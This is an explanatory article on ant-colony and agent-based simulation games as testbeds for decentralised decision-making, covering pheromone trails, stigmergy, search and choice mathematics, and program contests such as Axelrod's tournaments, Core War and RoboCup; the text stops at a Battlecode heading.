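# Ant-colony and agent-based simulation games as testbeds for decentralised decision-making and collective intelligence

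## How an ant-colony simulation works

In an ant-colony simulation game, many simple units, drawn as ants, search a map for food and carry it back to a nest, and the score depends on what they achieve together. Some of these games are entertainment, some are teaching tools, and some are contests between programmers. Researchers use them to study collective intelligence and decentralised decision-making. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems that its members would solve worse alone or not at all. In decentralised decision-making, nobody directs the group and each member acts on what it can find out for itself.

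Ant-colony games are a type of agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many separate units each follow rules and the overall outcome results from their interactions. The modeller writes rules for each ant but no equation for the colony. Researchers usually call the units agents. Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, describe the traditional agent as an autonomous entity that makes local decisions and interacts with its surroundings and other agents by predefined rules. An agent's controller chooses its actions. In the simplest games the controller is a few if-then rules, but it can also be a trained network or a language model.

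### One tick of a foraging game

Time in these models advances in steps, or ticks. NetLogo's *Ants*, which Uri Wilensky wrote in 1997, is a classic example and small enough to go through almost line by line. Its world is a grid of squares with a nest in the middle and three piles of food at different distances. Each square stores a few numbers, among them the amount of food on it and the amount of pheromone. Real ants leave pheromone on the ground as a chemical mark that other ants can sense; here it is only a number. In the code on Modeling Commons, a site where NetLogo users share models, a tick runs like this:

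1. **Sense.** The ant reads the food and the mark on its own square, and the marks one step away: straight ahead, 45 degrees to the right and 45 degrees to the left. It cannot see the piles, the other ants or the map.
2. **Choose.** An ant without food picks some up if its square holds any, and turns round. If the square holds no food but a mark of between 0.05 and 2 units, the ant turns towards the strongest of the three smells. An ant with food ignores the marks and turns towards the nest, using a permanent "nest scent" that grows stronger closer to home.
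3. **Act.** An ant on its way home with food adds 60 units of pheromone to its square. One that has reached the nest puts the food down and turns round. Every ant then swings by a random angle of less than 40 degrees and takes one step.
4. **Update the ground.** Once all the ants have moved, every square passes some of its mark to its neighbours and loses some to evaporation, the steady weakening of a mark over time.

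Several of these details are modelling conveniences. Wilensky calls the nest scent a "trick", since real ants find their way home by a variety of means. Because a fresh drop of 60 units is far above the upper limit of 2, an ant in the middle of a busy trail does not steer by smell until it strays onto the fainter margins. Spreading creates these margins. If the user sets NetLogo's *diffuse* command to 50 per cent, each of the eight neighbouring squares receives a sixteenth of the mark, and a line one square wide becomes a band that fades towards its edges.

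### Coordination through traces

The ants in this model benefit from each other's discoveries only through marks left on the ground, never through direct messages. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through traces that individuals leave in a shared environment and others respond to.

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes the puzzle he faced, which was that each insect seems to work alone, paying little attention to its nestmates, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Some biologists had concluded that the colony was a kind of organism with laws of its own. Others, including the French biologist Étienne Rabaud, held that collective work was only solitary work done side by side.

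Grassé's work on termites suggested a way between these positions. The workers build with pheromone-soaked soil pellets, which they drop at random at first. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its smell attracts more workers, whose pellets strengthen the smell, and a pillar forms. With too few builders, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms. The insects therefore interact indirectly, through the half-built nest. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, states the principle for any kind of agent: work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or another.

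Insects can respond to the kind of trace they find as well as its strength. Theraulaz and Bonabeau report that paper wasps are about ten times as likely to add a cell to the comb at a spot with three walls already standing as at a spot with two. Simulated wasps with these odds built a rounded comb like a natural one. Changing only the probabilities in these two local rules, so that the simulated wasps built every time they met either kind of spot, produced a lobed and indented comb.

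*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) classes pheromone trails as external memory. This description fits the NetLogo model well, because each ant remembers only whether it is carrying food, while the trails give the colony a record of where ants recently found food.

### The arithmetic of a trail

Most ant games update the mark on a square by some version of one rule:

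new mark = (1 − r) × old mark + deposits

Here r is the evaporation rate, the share of the mark that disappears in each tick. If r = 0.1 and the ants crossing a square leave a total of 5 units per tick, the mark on bare ground goes to 5, then 9.5, then 13.55, and reaches about 32.6 after ten ticks. Growth slows because evaporation removes more as the mark gets larger, and the mark levels off at 50, where evaporation removes the same 5 units that the ants add. In general the mark settles at the deposit divided by r, so twice the traffic gives a trail twice as strong. Wilensky's code instead evaporates the mark after the ants have added to it, so with the same numbers, and ignoring spreading, the mark would settle at 45 at the end of each tick.

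When the food runs out, the ants have nothing to carry and stop marking the trail. The mark falls from 50 to 45, 40.5 and 36.45, losing half its strength in about seven ticks. After 66 ticks it is below 0.05, the faintest mark to which a NetLogo ant responds. Ants that follow the trail in the meantime find no food and wander off, and no ant has to signal that the pile is finished.

Evaporation therefore removes outdated information, but its rate is a compromise. With r = 0.01, the same traffic builds a mark of 500, which takes more than 900 ticks to fade and can lead ants to an empty site for much of that time. Fast evaporation can erase a trail that is still in use. Suppose r is 0.1 again, but a single ant leaves 5 units on the square every 20 ticks. The mark never drops below about 0.7. If the ant comes only every 50 ticks, the mark falls to about 0.03 before it returns, and other ants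 can no longer smell it.

Distance and the number of ants therefore matter a great deal. On a long path each ant comes by less often, so a distant pile needs more ants to maintain its trail, and Wilensky refers in his notes to a "critical number". A small colony can thus fail with rules that work well for a large one. Wilensky's simulated colony generally empties the nearest pile first and the farthest last, although no ant compares distances. Theraulaz and Bonabeau give the same explanation for why real ant species that recruit nestmates in large numbers settle on the closest of several food sources.

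### Searching, collecting and order without a plan

An ant following a trail is collecting food the colony has already found, which is called exploitation. Searching for new food is called exploration. A colony needs both, because it would miss a rich pile just off the path if it only followed trails and leave known food uncollected if it only wandered. In NetLogo's model, the balance depends on how much the ants turn at random, the limits on their sense of smell, the evaporation rate and the number of ants, rather than on a single parameter.

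Simulated ants also have to be told to explore. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues replaced the NetLogo ants' rules with written instructions to a language model, GPT-4o. Ants that carried no food and detected no scent mark tended to stay near the nest. They searched properly only after the researchers added an instruction to move away from the nest and turn at random.

Wilensky's rules do not mention trails. One ant finds a pile by chance and leaves a line of marks on its way home. A second ant happens to cross the line, follows it to the pile and adds its own marks on the way back, and the stronger line attracts more ants. If two piles are equally far from the nest, chance may decide which one the colony works on, depending on which ant gets home first. The result is emergent coordination, meaning useful order in a group's behaviour that no unit plans and no central controller imposes.

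The word "useful" matters in that definition because emergent behaviour isn't always coordination. Resnick's *Decentralized Modeling and Decentralized Thinking* describes two high-school students who simulated cars on a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the limit. Traffic jams emerged without any accident or obstacle to cause them, which surprised the students.

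### From flocking birds to SimAnt

*Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) is a famous early demonstration of the idea. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Each bird acted only on what it perceived around it, and the flock moved as one. The birds coordinate by watching their neighbours and leave nothing behind them, so no stigmergy is involved. Reynolds conceded that his success was hard to measure objectively, but pointed out that many viewers recognised a flock at once.

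StarLogo, a programming environment that Mitchel Resnick developed at the MIT Media Lab for students below university level, made the ground an active part of the model. It ran thousands of creatures in parallel on squares that could store, spread and evaporate a chemical. Resnick wanted to loosen what he called the "centralized mindset", the habit of assuming a leader wherever there is a pattern. In one project a student, Callie, programmed 1,000 termites to pick up any wood chip they bumped into and to put it down when they bumped into another. She and Resnick doubted that this would work, since termites would keep taking chips from existing piles. But a pile that vanished could never start again, so the number of piles could only fall. It dropped to about 100 after 2,000 steps and 34 after 20,000. NetLogo's ant model also began in StarLogo, and its developers converted it to NetLogo in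 1998.

Maxis published *SimAnt*, the best-known commercial ant game, in 1991. Its designer, Will Wright, drew on E. O. Wilson's book *The Ants*. According to Maher's *The Life and Times of Maxis, Part 1* (2026), the game sold over 100,000 copies, but Wright was a little disappointed because he had hoped adults would appreciate ants as an example of "distributed intelligence", and the buyers were mostly boys aged ten to thirteen.

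### Who chooses the actions

*SimAnt* combines decentralised control with control by the player. Its ants automatically leave a scent trail when they carry food home, and other ants follow the trail without any order from the player. But Maxis told players in the *SimAnt The Electronic Ant Colony Manual* that "you are the intelligence of an ant colony". The player steers one yellow ant, can call up five or ten others to follow it, and drags a knob inside a triangle to set what share of the colony forages, digs or nurses the young.

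Under decentralised control, each unit chooses its own action based on what it can sense, remember or be told locally. Under central control, one program receives all units' observations and chooses all their actions. For example, suppose ten ants are on an open field with a single pile of food 30 squares east of the nest, and ant 7 bumps into the pile at tick 40.

If control is decentralised, the other nine ants don't know about the pile at tick 40. Ant 7 needs 30 ticks to walk home, marking the ground as it goes. Ant 3 may cross this trail and follow it, but an ant searching in the far west may not find out for a very long time, or ever. If control is central, the program has the pile's position at once. It can send five ants there by the shortest route and keep the other four searching, and it needs no marks because it can store a map. The two cases differ only in where the information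 goes, since the ants, their senses and the food are identical.

Central control becomes harder as a colony grows. If each of ten ants has five possible moves, a decentralised controller chooses among five moves for its own ant, while a central program must choose among 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations for the colony. Each further ant multiplies that number by five. Pilgrim and colleagues note that a group's possible joint actions generally grow exponentially with its size. They also list the drawbacks of dividing resources among individuals, who must spend time and energy on signals, synchronise their work and live with limits on how much they can tell one another.

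Control is decentralised when each ant acts only on its own situation, even if every ant runs the same program and one person wrote it. As Resnick puts it, "You control the actions of the parts, not of the whole". In the 2011 AI Challenge, a programming contest, one program commanded every ant, so a win there is evidence of good planning but not strong evidence that ants could have organised themselves.

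Ant colony optimisation is a different method, which turns a problem such as finding a short round trip through many cities into a search for the best path on a weighted graph. *Ant colony optimization* (Dorigo, 2007) explains that artificial ants build candidate solutions on this graph, influenced by numerical "pheromone". The method produces a route, whereas an ant game scores what the units achieve while they move, sense and get in each other's way.

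### What makes a game a testbed

A testbed is a controlled environment with fixed rules and scores that lets researchers compare competing methods, and not every ant game is one. The rules have to be fixed and public down to small details. Wilensky's ant model and a version in the programming language Julia, which JuliaHub documents, both drop 60 units of pheromone per step. But Wilensky's code sets the floor and ceiling for pheromone at 0.05 and 2, while the Julia version sets them at 5 and 100, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

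The ants turn at random, so runs are repeatable only if the experimenter fixes the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The Julia version includes a seed among its settings. Comparisons need more than one seed because one lucky early find can determine the outcome of a run.

The simulation also needs a score, such as the food delivered within 1,000 ticks. Reynolds had no such measure for his flocks. *SimAnt* has a score, but it depends on the player's skill as well as the ants' behaviour.

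Finally, the experimenter must be able to change one setting at a time. The Julia version makes this easy because the number of ants (125), the evaporation rate (10 per cent) and the size of the pheromone drop are separate named parameters. The experimenter can set the drop to zero and rerun the same seeds with the other settings unchanged. The difference in food delivered shows how much the trail contributed.

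## What mathematics shows about searching and choosing with simple agents

Rerunning a simulation with one setting changed shows what that setting does on a particular map under a particular set of rules. Some questions about colonies are simple enough to settle by proof, and a proof can cover every map of a given kind or every possible program. A foraging colony must search for food whose position no ant knows and choose between options once the ants have found more than one, and most of this mathematics deals with these two jobs.

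### A fork in the trail

The best-known study of choice used Argentine ants, which mark the ground regularly as they walk. Deneubourg, Aron, Goss and colleagues (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, let a colony cross a bridge that split into two equal branches and joined up again. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but in the end nearly all of them took the same one. The researchers described the choice at the fork with a formula:

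P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. On the right-hand side, A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, and they stand in for the amounts of pheromone. The constant k is the attractiveness of an unmarked branch, so the first few marks matter little when k is large. The exponent n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. *Parameter estimation of a two-colored urn model class* (Le Goff and Soulier, 2014) gives the values from the 1990 study as n = 2 and k = 20.

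With these values the first ant chooses at random, and the second follows it with a probability of only 0.52. Once 30 ants have taken A and 10 have taken B, the next ant takes A with a probability of 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 0.74. A has had 75 per cent of the traffic so far, so its share roughly holds. At 60 to 10 the probability is about 0.88 and A has had 86 per cent of the traffic, so its share tends to grow. Under this formula, a small lead in share tends to shrink until 2k/(n − 1) ants have crossed, which is 40 ants here, and to grow after that.

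Le Goff and Soulier summarise what probability theorists have proved about the long run. If n is below 1, traffic evens out between the two branches. If n is above 1, every ant after some point takes the same branch. If n is exactly 1, the split settles at a value that varies randomly from run to run. The theorems assume that marks never evaporate and that identical ants reach the fork one at a time.

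The same feedback can lead a colony to the shorter of two paths without any ant comparing their lengths. Suppose one branch is twice as long as the other and ten ants set out along each. The ants on the short branch reach the far end first. At the fork there, the short branch has the marks of ten ants and the long branch has none, so each ant takes the short branch back with a probability of 0.69. Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) ran this experiment in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, and most colonies settled on the short branch.

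Feedback can also trap a colony. When Goss and colleagues offered only the long branch at first and added the short one half an hour later, the ants mostly stayed on the long one. The formula reproduces this. If 100 ants have crossed the long branch and none the short one, the next ant takes the long branch with a probability of 0.97. Evaporation does not necessarily help, because the ants keep renewing the mark on the long branch.

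Le Goff and Soulier point out that the earlier researchers obtained the fitted values by matching a curve to a plot, without estimating the error. In each of their own 50 trials, they sent 100 Argentine ants one at a time into a fork and removed each ant once it had chosen. One branch seemed to win in fewer than ten of the trials. Their estimates of n were about 1.1, close to the border between the regimes. When they simulated the same experiment with n = 1.1 and k = 3, 95 per cent of the estimates of n fell between 0.98 and 1.29, so even 5,000 choices can fail to show whether n is above 1.

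The formula does not describe what a single ant does either. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) tracked ants in an empty arena and estimated the pheromone on each side of them from the number of ants that had passed. An ant turned towards the stronger side by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their sum. Marks of 30 and 10 therefore produce the same turn as marks of 300 and 100, a proportional response like that of the formula with n = 1. Simulated ants with this rule still formed trails, and Perna and colleagues showed that a proportional response plus random error in direction produces the steeper curve at a fork. Different individual rules can thus produce the same colony-level pattern, so a simulation that reproduces the pattern is weak evidence that real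 ants follow its rule.

Random error also offers a way out of the trap, since ants that lose the trail may find something better. In *Diverse Stochasticity Leads a Colony of Ants to Optimal Foraging*, Shiraishi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2019) simulated colonies of 500 ants with two food sites. Some ants followed trails almost exactly, and the others were up to 10,000 times less sensitive to pheromone. Mixed colonies foraged best. Whether mildly or extremely erratic ants were the best partners for the exact followers depended on how the food arrived. Shiraishi and colleagues set the exponent in their choice rule to 10 by hand to sharpen the contrast, so the result shows that a mixture can help, but not what mixture a real colony should have.

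Proving that a whole colony with evaporating trails will settle on the shortest path is much harder than analysing one fork, because the ants' moves and the marks they leave affect each other. Jarne Ornia, Zufiria and Mazo (2021) note in *Mean Field Behaviour of Collaborative Multi-Agent Foragers* that little is known about such guarantees. They let the number of ants go to infinity, so that chance averages out and ordinary equations describe the share of ants on each square. One theorem they build on requires every possible move to keep some minimum probability, so ants never stop exploring. The speed it guarantees is very low. With a minimum of 0.1 on a map ten steps across, the bound would allow about 10²² ticks, though real convergence may be far quicker.

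### Committing once enough scouts agree

Some ants, such as *Temnothorax albipennis*, choose a new home without trails. Scouts inspect possible sites and lead nestmates to them one at a time, in what biologists call tandem runs. The colony commits to a site once the number of ants there reaches a threshold, or quorum. An ant at the site only has to sense whether enough others are present, and no ant tallies the whole colony's choices.

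*Decentralized decision making by an ant colony* (Pradhan, Patra and Chowdhury, 2021) models how a colony of 300 ants chooses a new nest. The colony has 100 scouts, 70 active ants whom the scouts recruit, and 130 passive ants whom the others carry to the new nest. Each scout decides by a drift-diffusion process, a model that psychologists developed for human choices. The scout keeps a tally of evidence that starts at 5. At each step the tally rises by one with probability 0.52, favouring the better nest, or falls by one with probability 0.48. The scout picks the better nest if the tally reaches 10 and the worse nest if it reaches 0. The paper gives the scout a 57 per cent chance of choosing correctly, in line with measurements on real scouts. The textbook formula for this process gives about 60 per cent.

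A lone scout could choose more accurately by requiring more evidence. If the two limits lie m steps either side of the start, the chance of a correct choice is 1 / (1 + (0.48/0.52)^m). With m = 5, the average decision takes about 25 steps. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the scout needs m = 28, and the average decision takes about 565 steps. The colony can reach the same accuracy by majority vote. If 100 scouts decide separately, each with a 57 per cent chance of being right, there is a 90 per cent chance that more than half of them favour the better nest. Ten scouts would be too few, because they produce a correct majority only 56 per cent of the time and a tie 22 per cent of the time.

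This arithmetic depends on the scouts making independent mistakes. If a site has a flaw that no scout can detect, all of them will overrate it, and adding scouts won't help. The quorum also has to be high enough, because a colony that committed to the first scout's choice would be as unreliable as that scout. But a high quorum delays the move while the old nest is uninhabitable. Biologists have directly measured the accuracy of whole colonies and of single ants, so experiments can test this prediction.

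Even when more scouts favour the better nest, recruitment can bring more ants to the worse one. Pradhan and colleagues treat the path to each nest as a row of 3-millimetre places that hold one ant each. The flow of ants is then proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of places that are full, so it is greatest when half are full. On average, 57 scouts recruit for the better nest and 43 for the worse. Over long paths, the larger team brings more ants. But if both nests were only 10 centimetres away, each round trip would have about 67 places, and the 57 scouts would crowd their path so much that their flow would be only about half that of the 43.

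### Searching without communication

Before a colony can choose between sites, its ants have to find them. *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication* (Feinerman, Korman and colleagues, 2012) models this task in a way that many theorists have since adopted. A number k of identical ants start from a nest on an infinite, empty grid. An adversary has hidden one piece of food D steps away, and the ants know neither the distance nor the direction. Each ant moves one square per tick and cannot communicate after leaving the nest. Performance is measured by the average time until any ant reaches the food. The model resembles foraging by desert ants, which search far apart and leave no chemical trails.

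No program can do this faster than a certain limit, and the argument takes only a few steps.

1. Walking to food D steps away takes at least D ticks.
2. There are 2D(D + 1) squares within D steps of the nest, not counting the nest itself. In each tick, k ants can step on at most k new ones.
3. Suppose a program needed an average time T of less than D²/4k. After 2T ticks its ants would have stepped on fewer than D²/2 squares, which is less than half of those within reach. So there must be at least one square that the ants have visited by then with a probability below one half.
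4. The adversary hides the food on that square. More than half the time the search lasts longer than 2T, so its average is above T, which contradicts the assumption.

The search time is therefore at least D + D²/k, up to a constant factor that does not depend on D or k. For D = 50, this expression is 50 + 2,500 = 2,550 with one ant and 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 with 200 ants, so 200 ants are at best about 40 times as fast as one, rather than 200 times. The first 50 ants bring the figure down to 100, the next 150 lower it by less than 40 ticks, and no number of ants brings it below 50.

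Feinerman and colleagues note that the limit holds even if the ants know k and communicate freely. It therefore also applies to a central program that sees everything the ants see.

Decentralised ants can come close to the limit, but not if they step at random in all directions, because their average time to find the food is then infinite, however many ants there are and however near the food is. Ants that head out in nearly straight lines, as in extreme forms of the Lévy walk (many short moves and a few very long ones), avoid overlap but miss food close to home. Contest entrants have also tried Lévy walks.

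*The ANTS Problem* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) gives a search program that works when every ant knows k, the number of ants. Each ant picks a random square within r steps of the nest, walks straight to it, searches outwards in a spiral for 4r²/k steps and goes home. It then doubles r and repeats, regularly starting over from a small r so that it doesn't neglect nearby food. With 200 ants and r = 64, each spiral is about 82 steps long. Together the ants search some 16,400 squares in a region of about 8,300, but because they choose their spots blindly, they miss a given square well inside the region about one time in seven. Repeated trips make up for these misses, and the average time to find food stays within a constant factor of D + D²/k, where D is the food's distance from the nest.

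The length of the spiral depends on k, so an ant that doesn't know k can't tell how long to make it. A lone ant should search thoroughly near the nest, while an ant with a million nestmates should hurry to some distant spot. An ant that doesn't know the colony size has to do a share of the work for every possible size, and the number of sizes that differ by a constant factor grows with the logarithm of k. Feinerman and colleagues proved that no program that works without knowing k stays within a constant multiple of log k times the ideal search time, but for any ε above 0 there is one that stays within a constant multiple of (log k)^(1+ε) times the ideal. For 200 ants the base-2 logarithm is about 7.6, so not knowing the colony size can slow the search considerably.

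The ants need very little information to avoid the penalty. They only have to know k to within a factor of two, so it is enough to know roughly how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it. Feinerman and Korman proved that about log log k bits are both necessary and sufficient, which is three bits for 200 ants and five for a million. Ants could acquire these bits in the nest before setting out. The theorem also gives biologists an indirect way to study memory. If experiments showed that desert ants search in close to the ideal time, the ants would have to leave the nest with at least that much information in memory. A contest programmer who knows the colony size in advance can write it into the code.

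### How few ants, and how little memory

An ant following the spiral program must count its steps and remember the way home. A finite-state machine, a controller with a fixed list of states and no other memory, cannot do either over long distances. For example, a machine with 100 states cannot in general track whether it is 101 or 1,001 steps from the nest.

Ants can make up for this by meeting. In *Ants: Mobile Finite State Machines*, Emek, Langner and colleagues (2013) gave each ant a constant amount of memory and let it sense only the states of other ants on its own square. Their ants search in teams of five. Four act as guides, waiting at equal distances north, south, east and west of the nest. The fifth, the explorer, walks diagonally from guide to guide, turning at each one to trace a diamond round the nest. Each guide then moves outwards to the next free square on its line, so the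 next lap is wider. The guides' positions mark the distance from the nest, so the explorer doesn't need to know it.

With n ants, this program finds the food in a time of the order of D + D²/n, with high probability, although no ant knows n or D. Short-range communication thus removes the extra search time caused by not knowing the colony's size. This estimate leaves out constant factors, which can be large. One lap at distance 50 takes 400 ticks, more than six times the 62.5 that the expression gives for 200 ants.

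Emek, Langner and colleagues (2014), in *How many ants does it take to find the food?*, showed that the smallest team that can find the food in a finite average time depends on the ants' computing ability and on whether they move in step. The minimum is three for finite-state ants that move in step and make random choices. Cohen, Emek and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring an Infinite Space with Finite Memory Scouts*, proved that two such ants are never enough on the plane, whatever their program, and filled a gap in the earlier proof that one is not enough. If two ants could succeed, they would have to keep meeting at short intervals, and the pair would behave like one explorer that can see a little way around itself. Cohen and colleagues showed that such an explorer eventually gets stuck in one region. From then on, each ant is alone whenever it leaves that region, and a single finite-state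 ant can return reliably only from a few narrow strips of the plane, so the pair leaves most of the plane unsearched.

Without random choices, the minimum number of ants rises to four, according to the survey of earlier work in *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (2023). Ants that cannot sense one another can use marks on the ground instead. *Optimal and Resilient Pheromone Utilization in Ant Foraging* (2015) proves that finite-state ants that communicate only by pheromone and make no random choices need a number of marks proportional to D to be sure of finding the food. In these models, nestmates or marks on the ground can replace an ant's memory, but the ant needs at least one of the three.

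### How hard it is to find the best program

All these programs came from people who thought hard about one task. A contest entrant might prefer a general method that takes the rules of any ant game and returns the best program for it. Theorists study this question with a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world, such as the position of every ant, mark and piece of food;
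- a set of actions for each ant;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all the ants;
- one shared score for each tick, which depends on the state and the actions;
- what each ant observes, which is usually much less than the state;
- the number of ticks in the game.

A program for an ant is a table that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the ant could have had so far. The table can't use what other ants have seen. The task is to find one table per ant that together maximise the expected total score.

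The tables grow quickly as games get longer. Suppose an ant has five moves and can observe only whether there is food on its square. In a game of four ticks, its table needs an entry for each of 15 possible histories, which allows 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, different programs. Two ants have about 10²¹ possible pairs of programs. In a game of ten ticks there are 1,023 histories, and the number of possible programs for a single ant has more than 700 digits.

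A clever method might avoid trying every set of programs, but no method is fast for every game. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether some set of programs reaches a given score is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and when the game lasts no more ticks than it has states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. It follows that, whether or not P equals NP, no algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

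The same problem for a central program that receives all the observations is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard but probably less so. A central program can summarise everything the ants have seen as one set of probabilities for the state of the world, and then plan from that. Two separate ants have no such common summary, so each must allow for everything the other might have seen and what the other would do in response. If the ants could share every observation instantly and without penalty, the decentralised problem would become the central one.

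The theorem rules out a general method that is both fast and certain to find the best colony program. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) proved in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* that guaranteeing a near-optimal score is also NEXP-hard. But both results concern the worst case over all possible games, and a particular game can be easy. For example, searching an empty grid is a decentralised problem with partial information, and a short program solves it to within a constant factor of the ideal.

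In practice people give up the guarantee and search a smaller class of programs. If every ant in the example runs the same finite-state machine with four states, there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, machines to consider. That is slightly fewer than the number of tables for one ant in a four-tick game, and it stays the same if the game lasts 10,000 ticks. The ants can still take different roles because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, one shared machine can contain a separate set of states for each role, and each ant can start in the set for its role. However, the designer has no assurance that the best small machine is close to the best possible program.

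### What the proofs leave out

A testbed can measure programs against a limit that no program can exceed. Suppose food lies 50 steps from the nest, each ant carries one unit at a time, and the game lasts 1,000 ticks. A round trip takes 100 ticks, so 200 ants can deliver at most 2,000 units under any program, central or decentralised. A program that delivers 1,500 units can therefore be improved by at most a third. Ranking programs against each other doesn't show how much improvement is possible, since all of them may be poor.

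The search proofs, however, assume an empty, endless grid, and a single wall can make a program that works there fail. In a five-ant team, if a wall keeps the western guide from its place, the explorer walks past the point where it should have turned and never comes back. According to *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles*, no single finite-state machine can explore every maze on a grid. A machine with seven pebbles that it can put down and pick up again can explore any connected region, but this result does not cover how long the exploration takes.

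The search models also leave out crowding. They let any number of ants stand on the same square, whereas many games allow only one. Collisions can reverse the outcome at a fork. *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008) describes ants on a narrow bridge with two branches. When two ants met head-on at the fork, the one pushed back took the other branch about 60 per cent of the time. The colony ended up using both branches equally, although under the choice formula with n = 2 one branch wins. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a similar effect when the branches lead to different food sources. With few ants the choice is random, with more ants one trail wins, and when the food becomes crowded a second trail forms.

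Opponents change the problem more deeply. The adversary in the search problem hides the food once and then does nothing, but an enemy colony can take the food, stand on the trail or kill a guide, and it can adapt to what the first colony does. The Dec-POMDP also assumes that all agents share one score. With two opposing colonies, there is generally no single best program, because the best choice depends on which program the other colony runs.

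## How contests between programs that control many units began and changed

When the best program depends on the opponent, one practical way to find good programs is to hold a contest in which people submit programs that play one another under published rules. In the first well-known contests, each program controlled a single player. Later contests had each side control a team, an army or a colony.

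### One player each: Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod felt that existing research offered little help to people playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and he reported his remedy in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). In this game, two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores more in any single round, but two players who always defect score only a third as much as two who always cooperate.

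Fourteen specialists sent programs to Axelrod. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won with the highest total score. Axelrod published his analysis and held a second, larger tournament in which entrants did not know how long a match would last. Tit for tat won again.

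It is doubtful how much this shows about tit for tat. By design, tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit for tat would have come last in the first tournament if Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points. They also tried every way of splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 per cent.

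Luck also played a part, since some programs made random choices and Axelrod ran his second tournament only once. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries' surviving code working and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won 31 per cent. The original runner-up usually did much worse. Its code contained a bug, which Knight and colleagues corrected, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected the 1980 result.

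### Copies in a shared memory: Core War

Core War turned the contest into a fight. *Core War Frequently Asked Questions* traces the game to guidelines that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney of the University of Western Ontario issued in March 1984. Dewdney had heard a story about a program that copied itself through a company's computers until somebody wrote a second program to hunt it down, and he wanted to see such a battle. Two programs share a block of memory and take turns executing one instruction at a time. Each tries to overwrite the other's code, and a program that can no longer run loses.

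A Core War program can also start copies of itself, which makes it a kind of colony. The copies share the single instruction that their side gets per turn, so each of ten copies runs at a tenth of the speed. The first international tournament, at the Computer Museum in Boston in 1986, attracted 31 entries. Dewdney reports in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* that the winner, MICE, was only eight instructions long. It repeatedly copied itself to a location 833 addresses further on. Each copy checked whether anything had overwritten its own first instruction and stopped if so, and no copy directed the others. The result is thin evidence that MICE was the best entry, because it won the three-program final by beating one opponent, and the other two pairings were draws.

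### One program per player: RoboCup

The founders of RoboCup, the robot soccer world cup, wanted a successor to computer chess as a standard problem for artificial intelligence. In chess, one program sees the whole board and moves every piece, one at a time. *RoboCup* (Kitano, Asada and colleagues) contrasts this with soccer, where the situation changes in real time, each player has incomplete information and control is distributed. The competition's official goal is for humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by the middle of this century.

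RoboCup also has a simulation league, so most research on teamwork did not have to wait for such robots. Its simulator, which Itsuki Noda wrote, enforces decentralised control. Each program controls one player, and the programs may communicate only through the simulator. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Soccer Server* describes what a player can perceive. A player hears teammates only within 50 metres, and if several shout at once, it hears a random one unless it has chosen whom to listen to. Under the standard settings, a message holds ten bytes. A player with a 60-degree view gets a new picture every cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second, while one with a 180-degree view gets one only every third cycle. Players therefore have to decide what to pay attention to as well as where to run.

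Twenty-nine teams entered the first simulation league, in Nagoya in 1997. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Introduction* attributes Humboldt University's win largely to the simulator's lack of a maximum ball speed. The team's players kicked the ball around themselves, adding speed each time, and then shot faster than anyone had thought possible. No opponent could beat them, however good its strategy. The organisers added a speed limit straight after the competition, and a nearly unchanged version of the team finished about halfway down the table in 1998. The manual treats this as evidence that the other teams had improved, but the loss of the fast shot may explain part of the drop.

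### An army that changes every year: Battlecode

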